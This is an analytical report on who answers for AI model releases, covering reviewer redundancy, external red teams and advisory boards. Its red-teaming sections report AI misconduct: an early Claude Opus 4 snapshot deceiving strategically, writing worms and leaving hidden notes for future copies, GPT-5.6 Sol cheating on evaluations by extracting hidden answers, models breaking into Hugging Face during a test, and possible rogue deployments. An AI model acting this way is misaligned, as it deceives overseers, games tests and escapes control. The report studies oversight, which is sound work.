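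But reviewers often rely on the same evidence. Suppose all three read only the lab's own test report, which has a 0.80 chance of containing a sign of the flaw. If they never overlook the sign, the three together catch the flaw with probability 0.80, the same as one such reviewer alone. If each notices the sign only half the time, each has a 0.40 chance of catching the flaw, as before, but together they catch it with probability 0.80 × (1 − 0.50³) = 0.70.

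| Each reviewer's chance of catching the flaw | Three reviewers with independent evidence | Three reviewers who read the same report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.992 | 0.80 |
| 0.40 | 0.784 | 0.70 |

Three reviewers who share one report can at best do as well as one careful reader, and they do worse as soon as they all start to shirk and overlook things.

These figures also assume that one reviewer spotting the flaw is enough to stop the release. That would be true if every reviewer had a veto, but an adviser has to persuade the chief executive. If the chief executive stops the release only when at least two of three independent reviewers object, the chance of preventing it falls from 0.992 to 0.896 with the careful reviewers and from 0.784 to 0.352 with the relaxed ones.

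### How much do people actually slacken?

Social loafing is when people put less effort into a task in a team than they would alone. In classic experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when others joined in. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), loafing gets worse when nobody can evaluate individual contributions, when a colleague is good at the task, and when people's contributions duplicate each other. A panel of excellent testers who all run similar tests and publish one joint summary would meet all three conditions.

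*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which people checked an automated system while doing other tasks. People who worked in pairs, and expected only the pair's performance to count, each found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone. Even with their results combined, the pairs did no better than one person. This is surprising because two people who each find 25% fewer failures should still beat one person if they miss failures independently, unless the lone person already finds almost nine in ten. The partners may have overlooked many of the same failures, or the experiments may have been too small to detect a modest advantage.

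Cymek's own experiments are more encouraging. In each, about 60 people searched noisy images for a rare letter, a task meant to resemble reading mammograms. Some worked alone, and others made the first or second of two inspections. In one experiment, the second inspectors didn't see what the first had marked, and neither the first nor the second inspectors reduced their effort. In the other, the second inspectors saw scripted marks presented as the first inspector's, and they spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while the first inspectors spent 8.9. People who worked alone spent 7.6 seconds, which wasn't significantly different from either.

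The script marked nothing in the last 80 images, although they contained nine letters. The second inspectors found about three of them, roughly as many as people who worked alone. Together, a first and a second inspector found about six. So the second inspection was worth having even when the second inspector had been following a partner who suddenly stopped marking letters. But the pairs also raised more false alarms, 4.3 on average against 1.6 for people working alone, and a false alarm about a model can delay a release needlessly.

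As a precaution, a lab could therefore let outside testers finish their own tests before showing them its results. This would take some extra time because the testers would repeat the lab's work, but that repetition makes their evidence independent.

People who loaf may not know they are doing it. In *Lean back or lean in*, people inspected circuit boards either alone or with a robot partner. Those with the robot found fewer defects, yet both groups said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task. People can evidently feel responsible for a task without putting in full effort, so a tester's sincere assurance of having been thorough is weak evidence that they were. Cymek, who also worked on the robot study, told Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* that the study's main limitation was its laboratory setting and that the next step was to test skilled workers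 in real workplaces. Loafing is hard to reproduce in a laboratory because participants know someone is watching.

### What happens when nurses check each other?

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a drug before a patient gets it. A randomised trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), tested the practice with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In simulated shifts, the nurses gave 1,160 doses with planted errors. They caught 66.3% of the errors when one nurse checked and 77.7% when two checked separately.

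If the two nurses' mistakes had been fully independent, the double checks should have caught about 89%. The second nurse therefore added roughly half of the improvement expected from independent checks.

Almost all of the gain from pairing came from experienced nurses, who went from 63.2% alone to 82.5% in pairs. Nurses with less than five years' experience went from 73.0% to 67.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. A second comparison gave clearer evidence of loafing, because the less experienced nurses' detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Chief executives and specialist evaluators are presumably more like the experienced nurses, which is mildly reassuring. But the newer nurses did well enough alone that a lab pairing a junior tester with a famous one might lose some of what the junior tester would have found.

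The evidence from real wards is weaker. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking reduces errors or harm. Of the three good studies, one found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the rule. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses after double checks and 2.98 after single ones. That is 29% fewer, but its researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered to patients. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of hospital records, linked double-checking to lower odds that an error would be harmful,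 but an audit can't establish that the second check was the reason.

One likely explanation for the disappointing results is that many double checks aren't independent. One nurse may tell the other what to expect, and the second then confirms it. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* warns that a record of a completed check doesn't prove that anyone checked independently or attentively. A list of outside testers in a system card has the same weakness, because it shows how many people looked at the model but not whether they ran their own tests.

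### When does having to explain a decision help?

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, the pairs who did no better than one person had expected only a joint evaluation. Other pairs expected feedback after the experiment on how each person had done. Those participants checked about as carefully as people who worked alone, and their pairs found more failures than one person did.

Feedback on performance is a mild form of accountability, and stronger forms don't always improve judgement. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research and found that people think more carefully and self-critically under fairly specific conditions. Before forming an opinion, they have to know that they will need to justify it to an audience, and they shouldn't know which answer the audience prefers. The audience should be well informed, interested in accuracy, and entitled to ask for a justification. It also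 helps if the audience cares more about how they reached the decision than about the outcome. People who know what the audience wants tend to adopt its view, and people who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did.

This makes timing more important than it looks for the second test, whether the decision-maker must answer the advice with reasons. A chief executive who has to answer a tester's objections before deciding might still change course, but one who answers them after the launch has a strong incentive to look for arguments that the launch was right. Anthropic's outside reviewers ordinarily comment after the decision, which is less promising, though its internal critics comment before it.

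Consequences are harder to design well. Courts, newspapers and angry customers mostly get involved after something has gone wrong, and they tend to judge the decision by its outcome. An executive who expects this has a reason to be careful, but also a reason to collect favourable opinions in advance. A board that examines the reasoning behind every major release, including the ones that go well, would come closer to the audience that Lerner and Tetlock describe.

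## What do external red teams change about who answers for a release?

Outside testers at an AI lab see only what the lab gives them, whereas the nurses in the double-checking trial could inspect the dose itself. The lab usually picks the testers, supplies a version of the model, sets the deadline and limits what they may publish. Any of these choices can keep a finding from the person who decides on the release, or make it hard for outsiders to tell later what that person knew.

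### GPT-4 and its fifty experts

OpenAI began recruiting outsiders to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before it released the model. More than 50 experts took part, from fields such as cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* explains that the company chose them for their research or experience. It acknowledges that this favoured people with university or industry backgrounds and ties to English-speaking Western countries, and probably also the risks that academics and AI companies already worried about. A danger that nobody in those circles had thought of could go untested even if every tester did their job well.

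The experts worked with early versions of GPT-4 and later ones that had some of the safeguards. OpenAI ran its own adversarial test of the launch version on March 10, 2023, four days before the release. In a separate preliminary test, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, concluded that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own.

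In the acknowledgements, OpenAI thanks 41 testers by name and adds that taking part "is not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI" or of its policies. The title page lists only OpenAI as the author. This makes the testers, who had no power over the release, easier to identify than the people who had power over it.

The disclaimer is fair to the testers, who might otherwise get blamed for a release they couldn't stop, like the intermediaries in Oexl and Grossman's experiment. It also prevents OpenAI from treating the experts as co-signatories, which leaves the company solely responsible for its decision. Two government testers, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), similarly warned that nobody should read their results on OpenAI's o1 model as a sign that it was safe or appropriate to release. But OpenAI reports the number of experts near the start of the card and the disclaimer almost 30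 pages later, so many readers will have seen only the number.

### Who picks and pays the testers?

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's are the usual warning about examiners who depend on the people they examine. The company that issues a bond normally pays an agency to grade it, and can switch to another if it expects a better grade there. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their top grade to many securities made from risky mortgages, which later lost much of their value. Everyone involved could blame someone else, because banks had sold the securities and investors had bought them on the strength of the grades, while the agencies maintained that a grade was only an opinion.

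Some AI testers work under contract to the lab, as Apollo Research did for Anthropic in 2025. METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. It does accept access to models and free tokens, the units labs use to measure model usage.

Even an evaluator that takes no fee depends on labs for access to their next model. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan points out that labs give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". Chan thinks this is why testing periods are short and access is limited.

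For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR writes that its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced the project's design and some of its judgement calls. It objected to redactions only when they seemed fairly important, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't check whether an editor would have cut the same claims for ordinary reasons.

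Labs currently have less reason than bond issuers to shop around for a lenient examiner. Many investors could buy only highly rated bonds, whereas a lab can generally release a model without an outside examiner's approval. If a law required that approval and let labs choose the examiner, their position would be much closer to that of bond issuers choosing a rating agency.

### How long do they get?

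OpenAI gave METR an earlier version of GPT-4.5 a week before releasing the model in February 2025, according to a METR post preserved by Longterm Wiki. In April, METR wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, also quotes METR as saying that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* links the short test to reports, including one in the Financial Times, that competition was making OpenAI hurry its outside evaluations. This link is thin evidence about OpenAI's motives, though METR's description of its own working conditions is much better evidence that time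 was short.

The pressure hadn't eased by July 2026, when some testers told Axios they were getting days with a model instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection with other testers and reached its usage limit before finishing a large test.

A short test is more likely to miss a real danger than to produce a false alarm. If a tester gets a model to write working attack code on the second day, the lab knows the model can do it. If the tester fails for five days, the lab knows only that it isn't easy, and a criminal with five months may still manage it. Yet a lab can list either test as a completed outside evaluation.

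More time and access don't always give external evaluators a clear result. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version, a version without guardrails, and the model's unedited reasoning. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the software tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. But Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

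METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, relying partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was a sensible use of the evidence it had, but an evaluator who relies on the lab's figures adds less protection than one with independent results.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

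A tester may also get a different model from the one the public gets. In 2025, Anthropic contracted with Apollo to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, a copy of the model saved partway through training. According to Apollo's summary, which Anthropic reprints in the model's system card, the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself, although Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally".

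Anthropic replied in the same section of the card that it had noticed much the same behaviour itself. It blamed most of it on the snapshot's excessive obedience to harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. It also criticised the tests as artificial, because most told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" and some involved companies with names like "SocialMedia Co." Still, it called the increase in this behaviour over its previous model highly concerning.

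Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts. It restored the data and made several other changes, since it didn't think the omission was the only cause. According to Anthropic, the final model very rarely obeyed such prompts. But the card has no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. Anthropic believed the model now behaved roughly like other deployed models in these scenarios, based on its own tests of similar ones.

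Apollo therefore advised against releasing a predecessor of the model that Anthropic released in May 2025, not that model itself, and Anthropic could reasonably say that it had dealt with the main problem before the launch. But Anthropic judged for itself whether its fix had worked. Apollo's scenarios may have been artificial, but they were equally artificial for every model, so running them again would have shown whether the model had really improved on the measure that had caused the alarm. In a discussion of *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter called it a strange choice not to bring Apollo back for the final tests, but thought that companies which neither admit such risks nor do much about them were far worse.

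The commenter has a point about the other companies. Fortune (2025), which reported Apollo's advice two days after the launch, noted that Google and OpenAI had recently been criticized for late or missing model cards. Anthropic published a warning that it could have paraphrased or left out, and explained why it went ahead. If the released model had later deceived its users in a damaging way, Anthropic couldn't have claimed that nobody foresaw it. In this case, an outside test made the lab's responsibility clearer, even though the follow-up was incomplete.

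If a released model causes harm and differs from the version the red team tested, both sides have an honest excuse. The lab can say that the red team's warning was about a different version, and the red team can say that it never saw the one that was released.

### Who edits the report?

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post before publication. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential information, and it says it didn't change any conclusion or soften its tone at their request. However, OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The same approval requirement applied when METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November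 2025.

The cuts may often be harmless. Lucas Sato of METR listed what the organisation had removed from its report on GPT-5. The removed material included details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report METR had sent OpenAI on August 1, 2025, six days before it published the evaluation. Sato said none of this affected the conclusions. But when a lab has a right to block, readers can't tell an evaluation that the lab never interfered with from one that it might have stopped.

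The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report had no right to approve the public text, which METR considers a meaningful improvement. But they could redact their own non-public information, and any of them could have left the project without anyone announcing it. So a company missing from such a report may never have taken part, or it may have left because it disliked what the evaluators were finding.

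In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and say that material had been redacted. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other AI developers, which is a legitimate aim and may even be good for safety. Because of the redactions, though, readers have to take the conclusions largely on trust, and METR ends up vouching for a lab whose decisions it doesn't control.

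Outsiders learn more when the tester publishes separately from the lab. The GPT-6 Astra card covers outside evaluations, but OpenAI publishes it. METR publishes its own reports on models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both from 2026, and says the labs' system cards also discuss these evaluations. Readers can therefore compare the two accounts, and the tester's isn't always better. When a reader asked which version of GPT-5 METR had tested, Sato agreed that METR's post should have specified it and recommended the relevant section of OpenAI's card as clearer.

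METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows what a tester can do with more freedom. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse, and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported it.

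METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published its original review together with an updated one and an account of the differences. It did much the same in March, when it reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). This is close to ideal for the test about reasons, because anyone can see what the critic objected to and what the lab planned to change. But Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 when METR finished its review of the Risk Report, so the criticism could improve the argument for that release or influence the next one, but could not affect the decision.

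### Who has to act on the findings?

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming for generative AI or worked closely with it. Eleven said red teaming typically began after developers had built the software, and four said it happened just before public release. By then, a serious finding means expensive changes and a delay, so managers have a reason to resist it.

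On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that letting the defenders win would save trouble. Another tester's group broke into a weather-forecasting system through a weakness that the defenders couldn't fix, and angry managers ordered the group to stop. The testers usually had little standing. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers.

Most of these people were in their twenties, more than half had under a year's experience, and few were outside testers. They worked on products such as an app for trying on make-up, so the study can't establish how often managers at OpenAI or Anthropic discourage bad news. It does suggest that outsiders have an advantage because they have no boss at the lab. One participant also thought internal red teamers become less creative because they know how the developers trained the model and look for flaws where the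 developers expect them. But outside testers have to work to the same launch date as everyone else.

The system cards don't specify who must respond to an outside finding. In the card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI wrote that its internal Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the results and determined that neither model reached the High danger level. The card identifies who classified the models, but that group only advises on releases.

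### Is red teaming security theater?

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six red-teaming exercises, including those for GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Anthropic's Claude 2, along with the research literature. It found no agreement on what red teaming is for, who should do it or what organisers should disclose. Organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour for only three of the six exercises. Some testers with limited time kept returning to subjects where the model failed easily, which would have left harder subjects unexplored.

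Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red teaming effectively behind closed doors, but they object to presenting it as an answer to every safety concern. They also propose questions that organisers should answer, including who is in charge of fixing the problems and how that person will be held accountable.

There is good evidence that testers' findings lead to fixes. OpenAI says the GPT-4 experts' findings prompted further research and testing, and that the company reduced the risk in many of the areas they identified, although many risks remained. For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red teamers. The *GPT-4o System Card* describes how OpenAI turned the risks it identified into measurements and built safeguards against them. Anthropic fixed the main fault behind Apollo's results.

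These are mostly the labs' own accounts, and they make it hard to tell how much the outsiders added. Anthropic had already seen most of what Apollo saw. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, but that figure reflects all of its safety training, not just the work of the 50 experts. Feffer and colleagues could judge only what companies had disclosed, so they couldn't distinguish a company that fixed everything without saying so from one that fixed nothing.

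The charge that external red teaming is theater is weak as a claim about safety, because testing that finds real flaws is useful even if the lab fixes only some of them. It is stronger as a claim about accountability, because none of these examples shows that an identifiable person had to fix the flaw or explain why not. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its varied engagement with outside testers. Such credit encourages labs to invite testers, whether or not the labs act on the advice.

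### How red teams do on the three tests

External red teaming does little to identify who decided to release a model. It produces a report that someone at the lab received, which could help an investigator with the power to ask who read it and when. Labs usually tell the public only that "we" considered the results, without naming anyone.

Red teams can help much more with the test about reasons. Apollo's recommendation was specific enough that Anthropic had to either explain itself in the card or leave an obvious gap, and METR's review identified particular errors that Anthropic could correct. The GPT-4 experts' contributions appear mostly within OpenAI's general description of the risks, so a reader can't tell which warnings OpenAI rejected. A lab owes a better answer to one published recommendation than to 50 contributions it summarises itself. Still, Anthropic seems to have published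 Apollo's advice voluntarily, and a lab that responds voluntarily may not do so for its next release.

The incentives discourage testers from criticizing a lab more than they discourage executives from overriding testers. A tester who embarrasses a lab may lose access to its next model, while an executive who overrides a tester mostly risks bad publicity, which the company shares. A tester's written warning makes later punishment easier, but someone other than the tester has to impose it.

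### Does testing just before release come too late?

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier. In a post quoted by Axios, he wrote that a capable model with bad aims "will cause harm during training or internal evals already". The week before the Axios article, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a safety test. METR concluded in its Frontier Risk Report that AI agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made those deployments very hard to stop. METR designed the assessment to recur periodically rather than wait for a launch.

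Hobbhahn's argument is convincing for harm that a model does on its own, but less so for misuse, because a criminal who wants to use a new model to attack a hospital normally has to wait until the lab releases it. A lab therefore has reason to test at both times. Apollo, for example, tested Claude Opus 4 early enough for Anthropic to change it, but too early to know whether the changes had worked.

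Earlier testing also avoids the problem that Lerner and Tetlock found with people who have already committed themselves, because a lab has committed to very little halfway through training. But testers would need more access than most have had. METR says that a traditional test before release can't establish whether models are merely getting better at hiding misbehaviour. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that these fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised.

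If a model does damage during training or testing, whoever allowed it to run under those conditions should answer for it. That person may be a research manager who isn't named in any system card and who made the decision months before the chief executive had a release to approve.

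## Do advisory boards change decisions or only lend approval?

An advisory board can tell a company whether it ought to release a model, whereas a red team reports what the model can do. The company may ignore the board's advice. Other boards, such as a committee of directors, can stop a release. Companies describe both kinds of board as oversight, but if a bad release goes ahead, only the directors, of the two, could have stopped it.

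Advisers without a veto can still change a decision if they persuade the people in charge or make their advice embarrassing to reject. They may also only give the company some respected names to mention. Outsiders can't easily tell which has happened, because a company will report agreement whether it listened to its advisers or picked ones who already agreed with it. Open disagreements reveal more about advisers' influence, and a dispute over erotica is one of the best-documented at an AI lab.

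### OpenAI's council and erotic chat

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on October 14, 2025, after a lawsuit accused ChatGPT of becoming a teenager's "suicide coach". The council had eight members, Belanger (2025) reported in *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the members would use regular check-ins and recurring meetings to advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

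That sentence makes it harder for OpenAI to blame the council later. But it uses the same vague "we" as the Astra launch. In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't say who at the company has to consider the advice, and it doesn't promise votes, published minutes or written replies.

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, starting in December. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that he hadn't told his employees beforehand. Erotic chat is a product feature and not a new frontier model, but OpenAI faced a similar choice about whether to release something risky to the public. The post at least made it clear that the plan was Altman's. It also committed him publicly when the council had met only once,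 which made it harder for him to change course on its advice.

OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and the members reportedly opposed it unanimously. They argued that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways around the age checks. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, warned that OpenAI could end up with a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the members it would go ahead despite their concerns. The Decoder's introduction calls the council's opposition a vote, but its fuller account does not, so there may not have been a formal ballot.

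The members had reason to worry about the age checks. At one point OpenAI's system was mistaking about 12% of minors for adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* (2026). At that rate, about 12 million of the roughly 100 million minors who used ChatGPT each week would have passed as adults. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

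By then OpenAI had moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the feature again, this time without a new date. A spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on "work that is a higher priority for more users right now", such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and improving its personality, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* (2026). The Journal revealed the council's opposition after this postponement. In the last week of March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely.

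ChatGPT's option for adult content still had no launch date in early September, and the chatbot was restricting erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

### Did the council's objection make a difference?

The objection apparently changed nothing in January, since OpenAI kept working on the feature. Its influence on the March decision is harder to judge because OpenAI had several other reasons to stop.

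OpenAI could well have shelved ChatGPT's adult mode even if the council had never existed. When engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Some employees doubted that the feature fitted the company's mission. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside", and The Next Web suggests that this objection may have been decisive. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* likewise points to investors and internal resistance. OpenAI was also cutting back on consumer experiments, and it announced the end of its video app Sora in the same week.

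The best evidence for the council's influence is the reason OpenAI gave in late March. Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Financial Times it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments before making a product decision. That reason is close to the council's warning about dependence, but employees had raised similar worries about compulsive use and chats displacing real relationships, so OpenAI didn't need the council to raise the concern.

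The council may have had more influence through press coverage than through its meetings. OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits that blamed ChatGPT for users' deaths, and in that context the phrase "sexy suicide coach" probably troubled investors who read it. If the publicity mattered, part of the credit belongs to whoever talked to the Journal, since OpenAI had set up no procedure for publishing the council's advice.

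The council's influence on smaller matters is easier to see. OpenAI says individual members helped it choose which parental controls to build first, and that their feedback shaped the tone of the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress. These changes were useful, but they improved features OpenAI already wanted to build.

OpenAI has also readily mentioned the council when the two agree. On February 27, a few weeks after members had objected to erotic chat, it cited its close work with them in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). In May it launched a feature that can alert a friend or relative when a user seems to be at risk of self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) credits the council's guidance and quotes one member, Munmun De Choudhury, praising the feature. Quoting an adviser who likes a product isn't dishonest, but the council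 looks more supportive than it was because the public learned of its help from OpenAI and of its objections from a newspaper.

OpenAI's announcement now lists six members without explanation, although Belanger counted eight at the launch. The other two may have left for ordinary reasons. If they resigned in protest, they did so too quietly for outsiders to learn from it.

### What happened at Google and Axon?

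Google announced an outside AI ethics council, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, on March 26, 2019, with eight members and plans for four meetings that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, mainly because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it and before it had met or voted on anything.

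Nobody can know whether Google would have followed this council's advice, but the protest shows that a company and its advisers lend each other approval. Advisers make a company look careful, and a seat on the council suggests that the company respects an adviser's ethical judgement. The employees objected to this second kind of approval. A lab that chooses only uncontroversial advisers can avoid such a protest, but it may also miss objections that a more varied group would raise.

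Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a more active ethics board. In 2019 the board recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being. Axon also doubted that the technology was reliable enough, so it gave up little by accepting the advice.

Three years later the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. On June 2, 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Board members had pleaded with Axon not to make the announcement. By June 6 the company had paused the project and nine members had announced their resignations.

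The resignations and the wider outcry halted the project within days, which the board's vote had not done. Axon's board had some advantages over OpenAI's council. It had taken a recorded vote, its members explained their objections in public, and they were arguing with a chief executive who had announced the plan under his own name. But members can resign only once, and Axon lost nine of its best-informed critics, who would no longer see the plans before the public did if the company revived the project.

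### How often does the FDA overrule its advisers?

AI labs have had too few recorded disagreements with advisers for anyone to calculate how often the advisers prevail, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had hundreds. The FDA decides whether companies may sell new drugs and many medical devices, and it can ask a committee of outside experts to discuss an application in public and hold a nonbinding vote.

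Zhang, Schwartz and Ross examined 376 FDA advisory committee meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015 (*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, 2019). The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation in 22% of cases, and in three-quarters of those it was stricter than the committee. If officials used the committees only to justify approvals, they would have little reason to turn down products that the committees supported.

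A later study of prescription drugs alone suggests that advisory committees have less influence. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs*, found that between 2010 and 2021 approval followed 97% of favourable votes, but also about a third of unfavourable ones. The two studies cover different years and products, and some of the difference in their results may also come from drugs that the FDA turned down at first and approved later.

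Neither study can measure how much the votes influenced the agency. The committee and the FDA's own reviewers look at much the same data, so they would often agree even if the FDA ignored the vote. The agency also decides which applications go to a committee and writes the questions.

In *Making Policy Public* (2014), the political scientist Susan Moffitt asks why an agency would want outsiders to discuss its work in public when officials supposedly prefer secrecy. Part of the answer is reputation. The FDA depends on doctors and patients to use approved drugs properly, and it gets blamed when things go wrong. Public meetings let the agency warn doctors and patients about the uncertainties. Moffitt argues that this can make drugs safer as well as protect the agency.

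Consultation can therefore be useful even when the motive for it is self-interested. OpenAI may have created its council partly because of the lawsuits and still have received good advice. But the benefit Moffitt describes depends on the discussion being public. Doctors can learn from an argument about a drug's side effects because it happens in public, but parents couldn't learn from the council's January warning until the Journal printed it.

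### The aducanumab approval

In a well-known recent case, the FDA went against its advisers on aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two nearly identical trials early because they seemed to be failing, and then concluded from further data that one of them had succeeded. On November 6, 2020, the FDA asked its advisory committee whether it was reasonable to treat that trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

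The FDA approved the drug anyway on June 7, 2021. It used a different legal route, accelerated approval, which let the agency treat the removal of amyloid plaques from the brain as a sign that the drug would probably help patients. The agency hadn't asked the committee to vote on that argument. Three committee members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history" and later worked on the 2023 study of FDA advisory committee votes.

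Defenders of the approval could say that the committee had answered a different question from the one the FDA decided, and that patients with a fatal disease might accept more uncertainty than a panel of experts would. But everyone could see that the agency had changed the question, because the votes were on record and the FDA published its reasons and internal reviews, including its own statisticians' objections. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who headed the agency's drug centre, defended the decision in public. Two congressional committees investigated and concluded in December 2022 that the process had been "rife with irregularities". Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, largely restricted coverage to people in clinical trials, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

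Advisers who could not stop the approval still made it much easier to hold the agency to account. The consequences affected the drug, its maker and the agency's reputation more than individuals.

A large flaw in the comparison with AI labs is that the FDA doesn't sell the drugs it approves, although industry fees pay for much of its review work. A lab judges its own product and earns money if it approves the release. OpenAI's council is therefore more like a panel that a drug company hires for itself, and the FDA's record probably makes corporate advisory boards look more influential than they are.

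### Does the power to stop a release help?

OpenAI has said that its board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a launch until the company has dealt with safety concerns, a power that the company's well-being council lacks. Altman was a member when OpenAI created the committee in May 2024. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

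In October 2025 OpenAI included this power in its commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and were reviewing the company's restructuring. The committee would belong to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. It could order safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the company's ordinary rules would allow the release. Kolter would sit on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he could attend the company's board meetings as an observer. On safety and security matters, the company's directors would have to consider only OpenAI's mission.

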